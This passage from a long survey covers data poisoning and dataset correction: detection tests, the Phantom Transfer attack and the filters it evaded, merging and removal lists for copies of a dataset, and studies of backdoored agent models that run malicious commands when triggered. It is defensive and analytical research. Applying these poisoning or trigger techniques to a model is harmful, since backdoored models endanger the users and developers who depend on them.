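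Influence methods are better suited to investigating a problem after it appears than to checking data before training, because they need a suspect output to trace, and a backdoor produces none until someone uses the trigger. Estimating the effect of leaving out one sample can also mislead when many samples train the same behavior. Deleting one of the 250 documents behind Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor would probably change almost nothing, so even an accurate estimate would make each poisoned document look nearly harmless. TracIn partly avoids this by counting each sample's contribution separately.

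### A test with a mathematical guarantee

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove that a poisoning attack can be detected if it works well enough. Their test uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels for an input instead of just one.

The auditor chooses a score for how strange a label looks for an input, given a dataset. A label's p-value is the share of samples, including the new one, that look at least as strange. The prediction set contains every label whose p-value is above a threshold ε. If the data is exchangeable, meaning that reordering the samples doesn't change their joint probability, the set includes the correct label with probability at least 1 − ε.

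If two datasets are clean and independent, the prediction sets they produce both include the correct label with a probability of at least (1 − ε)². The two prediction sets therefore have no label in common at most 1 − (1 − ε)² of the time, which is 9.75% for an ε of 0.05. A good backdoor makes this happen regularly. For example, if an attacker's patch causes military jets to be labeled "airliner", the clean data produces a prediction set without "airliner" for a jet with the patch, while the poisoned data produces one containing only "airliner".

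The theorem states that if the clean data is exchangeable and someone effectively poisons it, the probability that the two sets overlap falls below (1 − ε)². It has several conditions:

- Every sample has a label from a finite list.
- The attacker changes existing samples to teach the model a trigger, and doesn't add new ones.
- For an input with the trigger, the attacker's label is outside the clean prediction set and is the only label in the poisoned one.

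The theorem depends heavily on its last condition, which defines "effective". This condition requires the two sets to have no label in common, which is exactly what the test checks for. The theorem doesn't cover an attack that often succeeds but leaves the model less certain. To use the test, the auditor also needs some data known to be clean, and Esfandiari and colleagues don't know how much is enough.

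In experiments on two image datasets with 0.1% of the data poisoned, the test missed 2.2% of new images with the trigger and wrongly flagged less than 1% of clean ones. A weaker attack, which poisoned 0.002% of CIFAR-10, still succeeded 69% of the time, but the test missed 48% of the images with the trigger. All the experiments used images, and the theorem doesn't apply to the unlabelled web pages in a language model's training data.

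### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector mostly gives false alarms when poison is rare. Take a dataset of 1,000,000 documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector that catches 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It flags about 238 poisoned documents and 10,000 clean ones, so only 2.3% of its flags are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

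where p is the poison rate, s is the share of poisoned samples caught and f is the share of clean samples wrongly flagged.

Improta's test with Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security flaws, shows this effect. Each dataset had 1,200 samples.

| Poison rate | Poisoned samples caught | Clean samples flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 of 60 (58%) | 80 | 30% |
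| 10% | 73 of 120 (61%) | 62 | 54% |
| 20% | 149 of 240 (62%) | 38 | 80% |

Semgrep caught about the same share of the poisoned samples each time, but a much larger share of its flags were correct as the poison rate rose. Most of that gain came from the higher poison rate itself, and the rest came from a fall in the share of clean samples it flagged, from 7% to 4%. Had that share stayed at 7%, 69% of its flags at the highest poison rate would have been correct. On a million samples with 250 poisoned, only about 0.2% of Semgrep's flags would be correct if it performed as it did at the 5% poison rate.

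How much these false alarms matter depends on what the auditor does with the flagged documents. A developer who deletes all 10,238 documents flagged by the 95% detector loses 1% of the data and leaves about 12 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to compromise a model in Souly and colleagues' tests. That may be worthwhile, unless the false alarms fall mostly on one subject or dialect. But someone who wants to publish a removal list or trace the poison to its source would have to check 43 flagged documents for each poisoned one, and few detectors are this accurate.

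### Checking only the records that differ

An older copy can make the same detector far more useful. Suppose the auditor has a copy from before the attack that differs from the current version in only 5,000 records, including all 250 poisoned ones. The auditor can then run the detector on only those 5,000.

| Documents checked | Poisoned documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
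|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 238 | 9,998 | 2.3% |
| 5,000 that differ | 238 | 48 | 83% |
| 500,000 that differ | 238 | 4,998 | 4.5% |

The comparison has removed 995,000 clean documents that the detector could have wrongly flagged, but the detector itself hasn't improved. To do as well on the whole dataset, it would have to wrongly flag only about one clean document in 21,000, instead of one in 100.

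Most of this benefit disappears if nearly every record has changed, as the last row shows. Such widespread change is common with web data, as Carlini and colleagues found when they downloaded Conceptual Captions 3M again. Rewriting a dataset or converting its format can also change every record, but putting both copies into a standard form before comparing them can remove harmless format differences.

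The comparison is harmful if the poison is older than the "clean" copy, because the poisoned records are then the same in both versions and an auditor who checks only the differences will never examine them. If 200 of the 250 poisoned records were already in the older copy, the detector would run on only the other 50 and catch about 48. The auditor therefore needs a reason to think that the older copy predates the attack, such as a hash of that copy dated before the attacker bought a domain.

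The 83% also depends on the detector wrongly flagging changed records no more often than others. This may be optimistic, because new or heavily edited documents could look unusual without being poisoned. If it wrongly flagged 5% of them instead of 1%, half the documents it flagged would be poisoned. The auditor would still have only about 475 documents to read, which is manageable.

### Phantom Transfer

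All of this assumes that a detector can recognise a poisoned sample, but *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack for which that assumption fails. The poisoned fine-tuning data seems to teach a model only to give short answers, but the trained model's responses also become more favourable to a chosen subject. A typical sample asks for 15 degrees Celsius in Fahrenheit and gives the answer "59°".

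The study, released in February 2026 and later revised, has four main subjects, which are Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. To measure the effect, the researchers asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or similar, and counted how often it named the attacker's choice. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

They tried to clean the data before training in several ways:

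- The word-frequency filter looked for samples with unusually common words.
- A language model judged each sample. In the "informed" version, the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what the subject was.
- Another language model paraphrased every answer.
- Four methods, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, looked for unusual representations.
- A classifier had trained on poisoned samples for the same four subjects.

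The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the attacker's choice after training on the cleaned data.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% (for comparison) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Language-model judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
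| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Four representation methods (lowest to highest) | 50–72% | 64–82% | 49–76% | 30–36% |
| Trained classifier | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The paper counts 11 defences, but that apparently includes random deletion, so there are only ten real ones. None stopped the attack for all four subjects. The word-frequency filters and the judges flagged at most 6% of the poisoned samples, about the same share as in clean data. The same kinds of filter caught every poisoned sample in a conventional backdoor dataset, so poor design alone doesn't explain the low detection rate.

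Paraphrasing worked better than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call the effect of even the strongest of these filters marginal. On GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the attack's success by more than half for three of the four subjects. It helped less on the larger GPT-4.1, where the success rate for Catholicism fell only from 64% to 44%. With 50 questions per test, differences of ten points or so between defences could easily be chance. Even after paraphrasing, though, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the attacker's choice at least 22% of the time. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar with a related kind of hidden influence, although in that study the researchers paraphrased the questions rather than the answers.

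Nobody has shown where in the data the poison is. In a post on the study, *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, the researchers acknowledge that they can't point to it even when they know which subject it targets. They suspect that a favourable view of something is associated with many small choices of wording, and that different models learn the same associations. This guess would explain why the attack works across models from different companies.

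The main datasets contained only poisoned samples. Unlike the gibberish backdoor, this attack depended on the share of poisoned samples in the data rather than their number. A mix of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. One reader of the post suggested that clean answers counteract a general change of opinion. Merging the data into a much larger clean collection should therefore weaken the attack. But a version in which the favourable view appeared mainly after mentions of Reagan worked with half the data clean.

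The attack's strength also varied unpredictably. After training on the Reagan data, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Gemma-4-12B only 6%. The study covers opinions and short answers in fine-tuning, not harmful actions or a model's original training. The researchers didn't formally test whether human readers could spot the poison. They recommend filtering the data, keeping records of where it came from, and testing the finished model.

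### Testing a dataset as a whole

A pattern too faint to see in any single sample may be visible across thousands. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for an instruction that would explain a whole dataset. Their method, SALVE, keeps a model fixed and gives it a list of numbers in place of written instructions, adjusting the numbers until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible. It then has the model put those numbers into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the wordings that best predict the data.

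The researchers tested SALVE on lists of numbers written by a model told to love a particular animal. SALVE produced an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven other methods of searching for instructions never did. It also recovered hidden tendencies towards flattery or malice from examples of preferred answers, and gave mostly generic instructions for randomly chosen data. But the researchers built all the affected datasets to produce such tendencies, and their main tests don't include Phantom Transfer.

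Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict how a dataset will affect a model before training. They average the model's internal representations of the samples, add this average to the model's processing while it answers test questions, and check whether its answers change. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each subject as its favourite.

| Subject | Before training | Predicted | After training |
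|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction for three of the four subjects and the wrong one for New York, and it badly underestimated the effect for Reagan. A keyword search and a language-model judge detected nothing. Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the added average and reported the best result, but an auditor who didn't know the outcome couldn't choose the strength that way. Every sample in each dataset carried the bias, and they expect data that mixes biased and clean samples to be harder.

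Both approaches improve on only looking for differences in a model's internal activity. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared 512 samples carrying a hidden preference with 512 ordinary ones, and concluded that the researchers probably wouldn't have identified the preference if they hadn't already known it. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) instead train the same model separately on several datasets from one source and look for a change that all the trained versions share. This doesn't require knowing the preference, but it requires several datasets written by another model and a training run for each.

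An auditor could run these tests on each source before merging it into a collection. A positive result would be a reason to leave out the whole source, but it wouldn't show which samples caused it. The maintainer therefore couldn't publish a list of samples to remove, and anyone who had already mixed the source into another dataset would have to find and delete everything that came from it.

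## Bringing differing copies back into agreement

When an audit finds differences between two copies, someone has to decide which version of each record is right and then get everyone who has a copy to adopt it. Programs can help decide if they have a history of each maintainer's changes, but the current copies alone don't provide one.

### Merging without a history

In the earlier example, A's maintainer deleted 250 poisoned documents from 1,000,000. B, a selection of 400,000 documents from the original A, still has 100 of them. Suppose A's maintainer has since added 1,000 clean documents and B's maintainer has added 500 different ones, so A now has 1,000,750 documents and B has 400,500. The table shows the results of three simple rules for merging them, with two cases for the last rule.

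| Rule | Documents | Poisoned | Clean documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything found in either copy | 1,001,350 | 100 | 0 |
| Keep only what is in both copies | 399,900 | 0 | 601,350 |
| Trust the newest copy, when that is A | 1,000,750 | 0 | 500 |
| Trust the newest copy, when that is B | 400,500 | 100 | 600,850 |

Keeping every document never loses a clean one, but it undoes every deletion. Keeping only the shared documents removes the poison, because A's maintainer had already deleted it, but it also discards all 1,500 additions and every document that B's maintainer never selected.

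Trusting the newest copy works only if the person who saved it last also corrected it. B's maintainer could make B the newest by adding a single document. An attacker who broke into either maintainer's account could make a poisoned version the newest by saving it.

### Merging against an earlier version

Programmers face the same problem when two people edit copies of one file. Version-control systems such as Git use a three-way merge, which compares both copies with their last common version, called the base, to find which side made each change.

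| Base | A | B | What happened | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Present | No change | Keep |
| Present | Missing | Present | A's maintainer deleted it | Delete |
| Missing | Missing | Present | B's maintainer added it | Keep |
| "Cat" | "Cat" | "Dog" | B's maintainer relabelled it | "Dog" |
| "Cat" | "Fox" | "Dog" | Both maintainers relabelled it | A person decides |

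Without the base version that copies A and B both came from, nobody could distinguish a document that A's maintainer deleted from one that B's maintainer added, because both are missing from A and present in B.

The right base for this example is the 400,000 documents that B's maintainer originally selected. With that base, the merge deletes the 100 poisoned documents, keeps all 1,500 additions and produces 1,001,250 clean documents. With the original A as the base, the program would treat the 600,000 unselected documents as deletions, and the merged dataset would shrink to 401,400 documents. The maintainer of a derivative therefore needs to record which documents they originally took as well as where they came from.

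A three-way merge also accepts any change that only one side made, even if the change is a mistake or an attack. Suppose someone merged UCI's copy of Iris with the copy in R, using Fisher's 1936 table as the base. R's copy matches the table, so the program would treat UCI's three wrong numbers as edits and put them in the merged version. It is safer to have the program list one-sided changes, and then to have someone check any that are unexplained.

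The base can be a manifest with one hash per document instead of a full copy of the old dataset. The manifest is enough to tell deletions from additions, and for a million documents it takes up about 32 MB. A maintainer who has withdrawn a poisoned version can still publish its manifest.

### Recording what was deleted

Without a base or manifest, a removal list can show which missing records a maintainer deleted on purpose. A list of SHA-256 hashes for the 250 poisoned documents would take 8 kB. B's maintainer could hash their own documents, delete the 100 that match and ignore the other 150 entries. People building new datasets could use the same list to reject those documents if they turned up in another derivative or a new crawl.

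Replicated databases, which keep the same data on several servers, also need a record of deletions. If one server deletes a record while another is offline, the second server still has the record when it comes back online and could copy it back to the first. Databases such as Apache Cassandra prevent this by replacing a deleted record with a marker, called a tombstone, that the servers copy to each other like any other data. By default, Cassandra can discard a tombstone after ten days to save space, so a server that stays offline for longer can bring the deleted record back.

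Someone with an old copy of a dataset may not contact its maintainer for years, so a removal list should never expire. Unlike a database's operator, who controls all its servers, a dataset's maintainer can't make other holders read the list.

BigCode, an open collaboration on AI models that write code, uses something like tombstones for The Stack, its dataset of source code. Programmers can ask BigCode to remove their code. According to its *Datasets* page, BigCode stores approved requests, with pointers to the code, to keep that code out of future versions.

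These requests name repositories (folders where programmers keep their projects), and the same file can be in several of them. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack*, the dataset shows only the alphabetically first repository for such a file. A file removed under one repository's name could therefore return under another's. The training set of the newest version, The Stack v3, keeps one file from each group of near-duplicates, preferring the repository with the most stars (users' bookmarks). If BigCode removed that file before choosing which one to keep, a near-duplicate could replace it. This may be acceptable when a programmer wants one project left out, but it would be a serious failure with poisoned code. A removal list for poison should identify the content by its hash, and the maintainer should also search for altered copies.

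Someone who could add false entries to a removal list could get everyone with a copy to delete good data. BigCode guards against this by checking that the person making a request owns the repositories. For poisoned samples, the maintainer could sign and date each entry, give the reason for it, and provide a way to reverse mistakes.

A removal list can also lead people to the material it is meant to remove, which is why LAION hid 2,236 links among about 65 million deleted entries. Listing hashes instead of addresses helps only against people who don't have the data, because anyone with an old copy can hash its entries and find the matches. This matters much more for illegal images or private records than for gibberish. In those sensitive cases, a maintainer could keep the list private and check hashes that holders send in, though holders would then have to trust the maintainer with information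 about their data.

### Voting among copies

If there is no record of the changes, a holder might simply accept the value that most copies have. Suppose there are three copies, and each is wrong about a given record with probability 0.1. The majority is wrong if two or three of them are wrong, which has probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Voting would therefore reduce the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. It could do even better when there are many possible values, because two wrong copies might then disagree with each other. The argument depends on four premises:

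- Each copy is right more often than it is wrong.
- The copies go wrong independently.
- Nobody can add extra votes.
- Each record has one right value.

Independence is the hardest of these to satisfy because most public copies have sources in common. The table shows what happens if copies from the same source always have the same errors and wrong copies always give the same wrong value.

| Origin of the three copies | Majority is wrong | All three agree on the wrong value |
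|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Two from one source, one independent | 10% | 1% |
| All from one source | 10% | 10% |

When two copies come from one source, they always outvote the third, so adding an independent copy doesn't improve the vote. The independent copy still helps find errors. It disagrees with the others on 18% of records, and checking all of those against the original would leave only 1% of the records wrong.

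Most copies of a dataset can share the same error, as they do with Iris. UCI's copy and the Hugging Face copy derived from it both have the wrong values for flowers 35 and 38, while scikit-learn's copy has the right ones. A majority vote among the three would choose the wrong values. The same could happen with medical scans, since Kirchhoff and colleagues found many of them in more than one dataset. An auditor should therefore trace where the copies came from, using MAP records if they exist, and count one vote for each independent source.

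Voting also tends to undo corrections. Right after A's maintainer deletes the poison, there is one clean copy and perhaps a hundred mirrors that still contain it, so a vote would restore the poisoned documents. On a site where anyone can upload a dataset, an attacker can also add votes by uploading more copies.

The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and allied agencies recommends trusting a caption in web-crawled data only if it appears with the same image on many websites, as Carlini and colleagues had suggested. But many websites can still carry content from a single source, as with Poison Fountain, and the rule would also exclude accurate captions that appear on only one site.

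Some records have no single right value. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. One warned that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective tasks. The warning was about votes among labelers, but voting between copies has the same problem when their labels come from different people. For such data, it is better to keep every label and record who gave it.

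When copies share an error, someone may have to go back to the original source. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of German bank customers that UCI has distributed since 1994. Its documentation mixed up or misdescribed the codes for eight variables. For housing, a 2 meant that the customer rented, but the documentation listed 2 as the code for owning a home. Comparing the data files could not have revealed these errors, because every faithful copy contained the same numbers.

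Groemping found papers describing the data's origins and used them to work out the correct codes. UCI received the corrected dataset in 2019 under a new name, South German Credit. Longjohn and colleagues report that researchers have still widely used the original, so correcting the data wasn't enough to get people to switch.

### Identifying versions and announcing changes

Holders of a copy need to know which version they have before they can tell whether a correction applies to it. Longjohn and colleagues, drawing on their experience of running a repository, propose that repositories assign a new version number whenever a data file changes. The repository would also publish what changed and why, and name someone who can answer questions. A permanent identifier such as a DOI would lead to a page that stays online even after the maintainer withdraws the data. Kaggle and Hugging Face can already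 issue DOIs, but many machine-learning datasets don't have one.

Permanent identifiers don't help if people stop using them. *Linking Literature and Data* (2011), a report on a voluntary system of dataset identifiers in astronomy, records that citations using the identifiers began in 2005, peaked in 2007 and fell to zero in 2009. Separate archives ran the services behind the links and had no contract or reward for maintaining those services, so a simple system upgrade could break the links.

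Users can pin a version by putting its exact identifier in their program, so that they get the same data every time. This makes results repeatable and protects users if an attacker replaces the latest version, but users also keep any poison already in the pinned version, even after the maintainer has removed it from the latest one. Users who always load the latest version receive corrections automatically, along with any new poison. A good compromise would be to pin a version and have the program check a list of withdrawn versions before each training run.

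Version labels can confuse users too. In 2023, amezasor asked in *Unclear mapping of dataset versions to project branches* whether version 1.2 of The Stack was in the "v1.2.a1" branch or the "main" branch. A BigCode member replied that "main" had the latest version, 1.2. But "main" can change, so a paper that gives only that name doesn't identify the data it used.

Records of corrections can themselves contain mistakes, as The Stack's changelogs show. The Hugging Face card gives 9 February 2022 as the cut-off for removal requests in version 1.2, while BigCode's website gives 9 February 2023. The later date must be right, because version 1.1 already covered requests up to 15 November 2022. According to the website, version 1.2 also left out some files flagged as malicious, which is a good reason to update. The changelog on the card, which describes the edition without near-duplicates, doesn't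 mention the malicious files.

### BigCode's rules for The Stack

BigCode has tried harder than most maintainers to get corrections to people who already have the data. To download the first version of The Stack, a user has to share their username and email address and accept these terms:

- They must update their copy to the latest version that the maintainers allow.
- BigCode will email them when that version changes.
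- If they share the dataset, they must include the terms and require recipients to accept them.

The email list solves a problem many maintainers face. The curators Zhao and colleagues interviewed said they couldn't track who used their data. Citations were a poor substitute, because a paper may cite a dataset only for its ideas. Maintainers also have difficulty enforcing rules about use against people they can't identify.

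BigCode's list still has gaps. Someone who gets the data from another user must accept the terms, but the terms don't require the user who shared it to send BigCode the recipient's address. BigCode also set up a discussion thread, lvwerra's *Latest version of The Stack*, for announcing new versions, but the opening post doesn't name one. A later post advertises a derivative of about 1.4 TB, made from "a reduced version of the original dataset", but doesn't specify which version. Users of the derivative would have trouble working out which removals it already includes.

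The Turing Way, a guide to research practice, reports 50,200 downloads of the first version by 3 May 2023. One person may account for several downloads, and there seems to be no published figure for how many of those users later updated their copies.

BigCode planned to release an update every three months. The cut-off dates for versions 1.1 and 1.2 were about that far apart, but both changelogs end with version 1.2. A removal request takes effect only in the next release, so the code stays in circulation longer when releases are less frequent.

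Removing code from a new version of a dataset also doesn't remove it from older versions that people can still download. In *Legal issue(s)*, arborelia complained that BigCode's search tool listed their code as removed from version 2.1 while Hugging Face still distributed version 2.0.1, which included it. This is one developer's account, but poisoned files could also remain available if a maintainer published a clean version without taking down the old one.

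The rules have changed between versions.

| | The Stack v1 | The Stack v2 | The Stack v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the newest code | 2022 | 2023 | August 2025 |
| File contents included | Yes | No, only file IDs | Yes |
| Programmers can ask for removal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stated duty to update | Yes | Yes | None in the description |

The page for BigCode's *The Stack v2* still requires users to update their copies. The description of Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, released in 2026, lists an open licence and removal on request but doesn't mention a requirement to update. If v3 has no such requirement, users can keep removed code without breaking the dataset's terms.

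Version 3 is also harder to correct because it includes the files themselves. Users of version 2 had to fetch the files separately, so a file that its host had deleted would be missing from later downloads. Including the files prevents anyone from swapping them afterwards, but it makes each download a complete copy that needs its own correction. Someone has already uploaded another copy of the v3 training set to Hugging Face. Its description includes a promise to remove code on request before each new release, but no explanation of how those removals would reach this copy.

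### Planning for corrections and withdrawals

A maintainer can plan how to announce corrections before releasing a dataset. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, propose that every dataset come with a document describing how its creators made it and how people should use it. The section on maintenance asks:

- who maintains the dataset, and how to contact them
- whether there is a list of errors
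- who will make updates, how often, and how users will hear about them
- whether there are limits on how long personal data may be kept
- whether old versions will remain available, and how users will learn that one is obsolete
- whether others can contribute, and who will check and distribute their contributions

Dataset creators also state in the datasheet whether the dataset relies on outside material such as web pages, and whether an archived copy exists. For a dataset distributed as a list of URLs, these answers would alert users to the risk of split-view poisoning. But a datasheet can't show whether two copies of a dataset match or list the datasets made from a copy. Gebru and colleagues say they did not intend datasheets for tracking versions or origins, although each new version of a dataset should have an updated datasheet.

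By January 2020, some academics had published datasheets, and Microsoft, Google and IBM were testing them internally. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) describes such documentation as common. But a dataset can have a long description and still give users no way to learn about corrections.

Luccioni, Corry and their colleagues (2022) found that poor records of when, why and how a dataset was withdrawn help keep it in use. They propose a framework, summarised in Ciston's (2025) guide to working with datasets, in which the maintainer gives the reasons for the withdrawal, a plan and timeline for carrying it out, a way to appeal, and rules for later access. Conferences and journals would also check whether submitted papers use withdrawn datasets. These checks could reach researchers who never visit the maintainer's page, but they wouldn't affect companies that don't publish their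 work.

The framework responds to datasets being withdrawn without explanation. Longjohn and colleagues note that the creators gave no reason in three of the six well-known withdrawals that Luccioni and Corry studied. Longjohn and colleagues suggest displaying a standard report where users previously downloaded the data. Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to datasets, similarly put a warning on its Tiny Images page against using the dataset.

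*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) adapts the framework to benchmarks, the test datasets developers use to compare models. It adds partial withdrawal, in which the maintainer removes or corrects the faulty part and keeps the rest, which suits datasets with errors in particular sections. An earlier study cited in the paper found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined in MMLU, a widely used test, but in only about 6.5% of MMLU questions overall.

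San Joaquin and colleagues also recommend contacting important users directly. If the creators have abandoned a benchmark, a government agency or industry group could publish the withdrawal notice, with independent reviewers and a right of appeal. The same arrangement could help with abandoned training datasets, but correcting those is more expensive because retraining a model is much harder than rerunning a test on it.

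### Guidance from US and allied agencies

The May 2025 guidance recommends storing data in a signed, append-only database where feasible. If someone permanently crops an image, for example, the database keeps the old version and adds the new one as a separate entry with a note of the change. Before each training run, the organisation checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, it stops the training and audits the whole database.

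A history like this would provide both the base for a three-way merge and a record of deletions. The guidance says organisations may still need to delete old material. If that material is illegal or private, they could delete it and keep a note of the deletion.

The agencies also advise maintainers of URL lists to download the content again periodically, verify that any changed items are clean, and remove or flag the altered entries. That would be a huge job for LAION-400M, where nearly half the images had changed by August 2022. The guidance gives no procedure for notifying people who have already downloaded the images.

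The guidance suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them. Given what Souly and colleagues found later in 2025 about diluting backdoors, this is a poor substitute for deleting the poisoned samples.

The guidance is also voluntary, so someone who runs an unofficial mirror has no obligation to follow it. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, says that defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure "are encouraged" to review the guidance.

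### Costs and broken comparisons

All of this takes work that maintainers may have little reason to do. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that datasheets take time and can expose an organisation to legal risk. People who hold copies may have to replace a very large file to get a correction. At a gigabit per second, downloading the 2.7 TB edition of The Stack v1.2 would take six hours, and the 15.9 TB training set of v3 would take about 35. A removal list would usually be far smaller, but the holder of a derivative might still have to repeat the filtering and conversion that followed the original download.

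A more basic objection is that correcting data makes results harder to compare. If a maintainer changes a dataset's files but keeps its name, other researchers can't repeat earlier experiments. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that benchmark developers may also resist changes that invalidate past results or damage their reputations. A company whose model does well on a flawed test has little reason to want the test withdrawn.

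Archiving the old version under its own identifier, with access only for approved research, would answer much of this objection. Researchers could then test a method on both versions to see how much the correction matters. This works well for wrong measurements and most poisoned samples. It is less suitable for material that is harmful to distribute at all, such as private records, because each archived copy could also leak.

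## Models trained before the data was corrected

Suppose every holder of dataset A and its derivatives deletes the 250 poisoned documents. The copies are now clean and consistent, but a model already trained on the old version keeps what it learned from those documents. Training adjusts a model's parameters to fit the samples, and the finished model doesn't use the samples again. Deleting the documents therefore doesn't change that model or any model already fine-tuned from it.

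### Finding the affected models

To find these models, someone has to know what each one trained on. A dataset's name isn't enough, as Hugging Face's list of models for Re-LAION-5B showed when it included one that was older than the cleaned data. A developer would need to record:

- the hash of each dataset version
- a manifest of the samples that remained after the developer's own filtering
- the model that the developer started from, if there was one
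- any model that wrote part of the training data

A developer may have filtered out some of the poison by chance. Comparing the manifest with a removal list shows whether a model trained on all 250 poisoned documents, 100 of them or none. The last two items extend the reuse graph to models, with arrows from datasets to models, from models to their fine-tuned versions, and from models to the datasets they helped generate. Even a complete record shows only that a model trained on the poison, so someone still has to check whether the poison had any effect.

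### A backdoor that survived later training

Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, but clean data at this stage does not always remove earlier poison. Instruction tuning removed much of the effect of the company claims that Graf and colleagues planted. Hu and colleagues found no such protection in their October 2026 study of models that run commands on a computer.

They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. Each model then went through three stages of clean training: fine-tuning on example conversations and commands, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. At each stage, they tested about 1,000 prompts for each of two triggers. One was text that could easily occur in a user's request, and the other was a rare string that an attacker would have to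 insert. The table shows how often the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Trigger | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The rates were low right after the original training because the model had not yet learned the conversation format. The backdoor appeared once fine-tuning taught it the format, so an audit before fine-tuning would have missed most of the problem.

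With the ordinary-text trigger, the final rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite pattern with their planted claims, so neither result gives a general rule about model size.

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. A model that produced the command in 8% of its attempts on every prompt would succeed on about 93% of prompts by this measure. An attacker may need only one success, though. The poison rate was also high, and the attack was much weaker at lower rates.

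Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of responses, and the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, versus 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before an agent runs them, for example by requiring a person's approval for risky ones. Such checks limit the harm from an affected model but don't remove the backdoor.

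### Retraining with an incomplete list

Training a new model from scratch without the poisoned samples removes their effect completely only if the developer has identified all of them. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that researchers often confuse. The distinction depends on the difference between the samples on the developer's list and all the samples in the training data that teach the unwanted behaviour.

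- Untraining aims for a model like one trained on D without S.
- Unlearning aims for a model like one trained on D without F.

Removing the influence of the listed samples removes the influence of all the poison only when the list is complete. If a developer retrains without the listed samples but half the poison is still in the data, the new model may have the same backdoor as before.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, measured how complete the list of corrupted samples has to be. They corrupted standard image datasets either by poisoning 1% of the training images with a BadNets-style patch or by swapping the labels on half the images in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They then gave each unlearning method a random 10% to 100% of the corrupted samples and tested whether the model's answers improved on new images that had the patch or came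 from the two classes.

Retraining gave the best results when the list of corrupted images was complete. With swapped labels, the results improved steadily as the list grew. With the backdoor patch, retraining gave no improvement until the list contained more than 80% of the 500 poisoned images, so a developer could find 400 of them, fully retrain the model and still have the backdoor.

Given Souly and colleagues' results, the number of poisoned samples left in the data probably matters more than the percentage found. But a developer facing an unknown attack can't tell how many samples it needs to work.

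Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) worked much better than retraining for removing the patch backdoor. It estimates the ratio of each parameter's importance for the known bad samples to its importance for the rest of the data, and shrinks the parameters with the highest ratios. SSD removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images identified. But it did not undo the effect of the swapped labels, and it lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about nine percentage points, from 90.5%.

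Goel and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. The patch backdoor depended heavily on a few parameters, some with ratios as high as 800, while the confusion between classes was spread over many parameters with ratios below 200. SSD works by shrinking parameters, so it does little other damage only if the unwanted behaviour is concentrated in a few of them. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) designed a later variant for incomplete lists, which cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

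### Unlearning with a complete list

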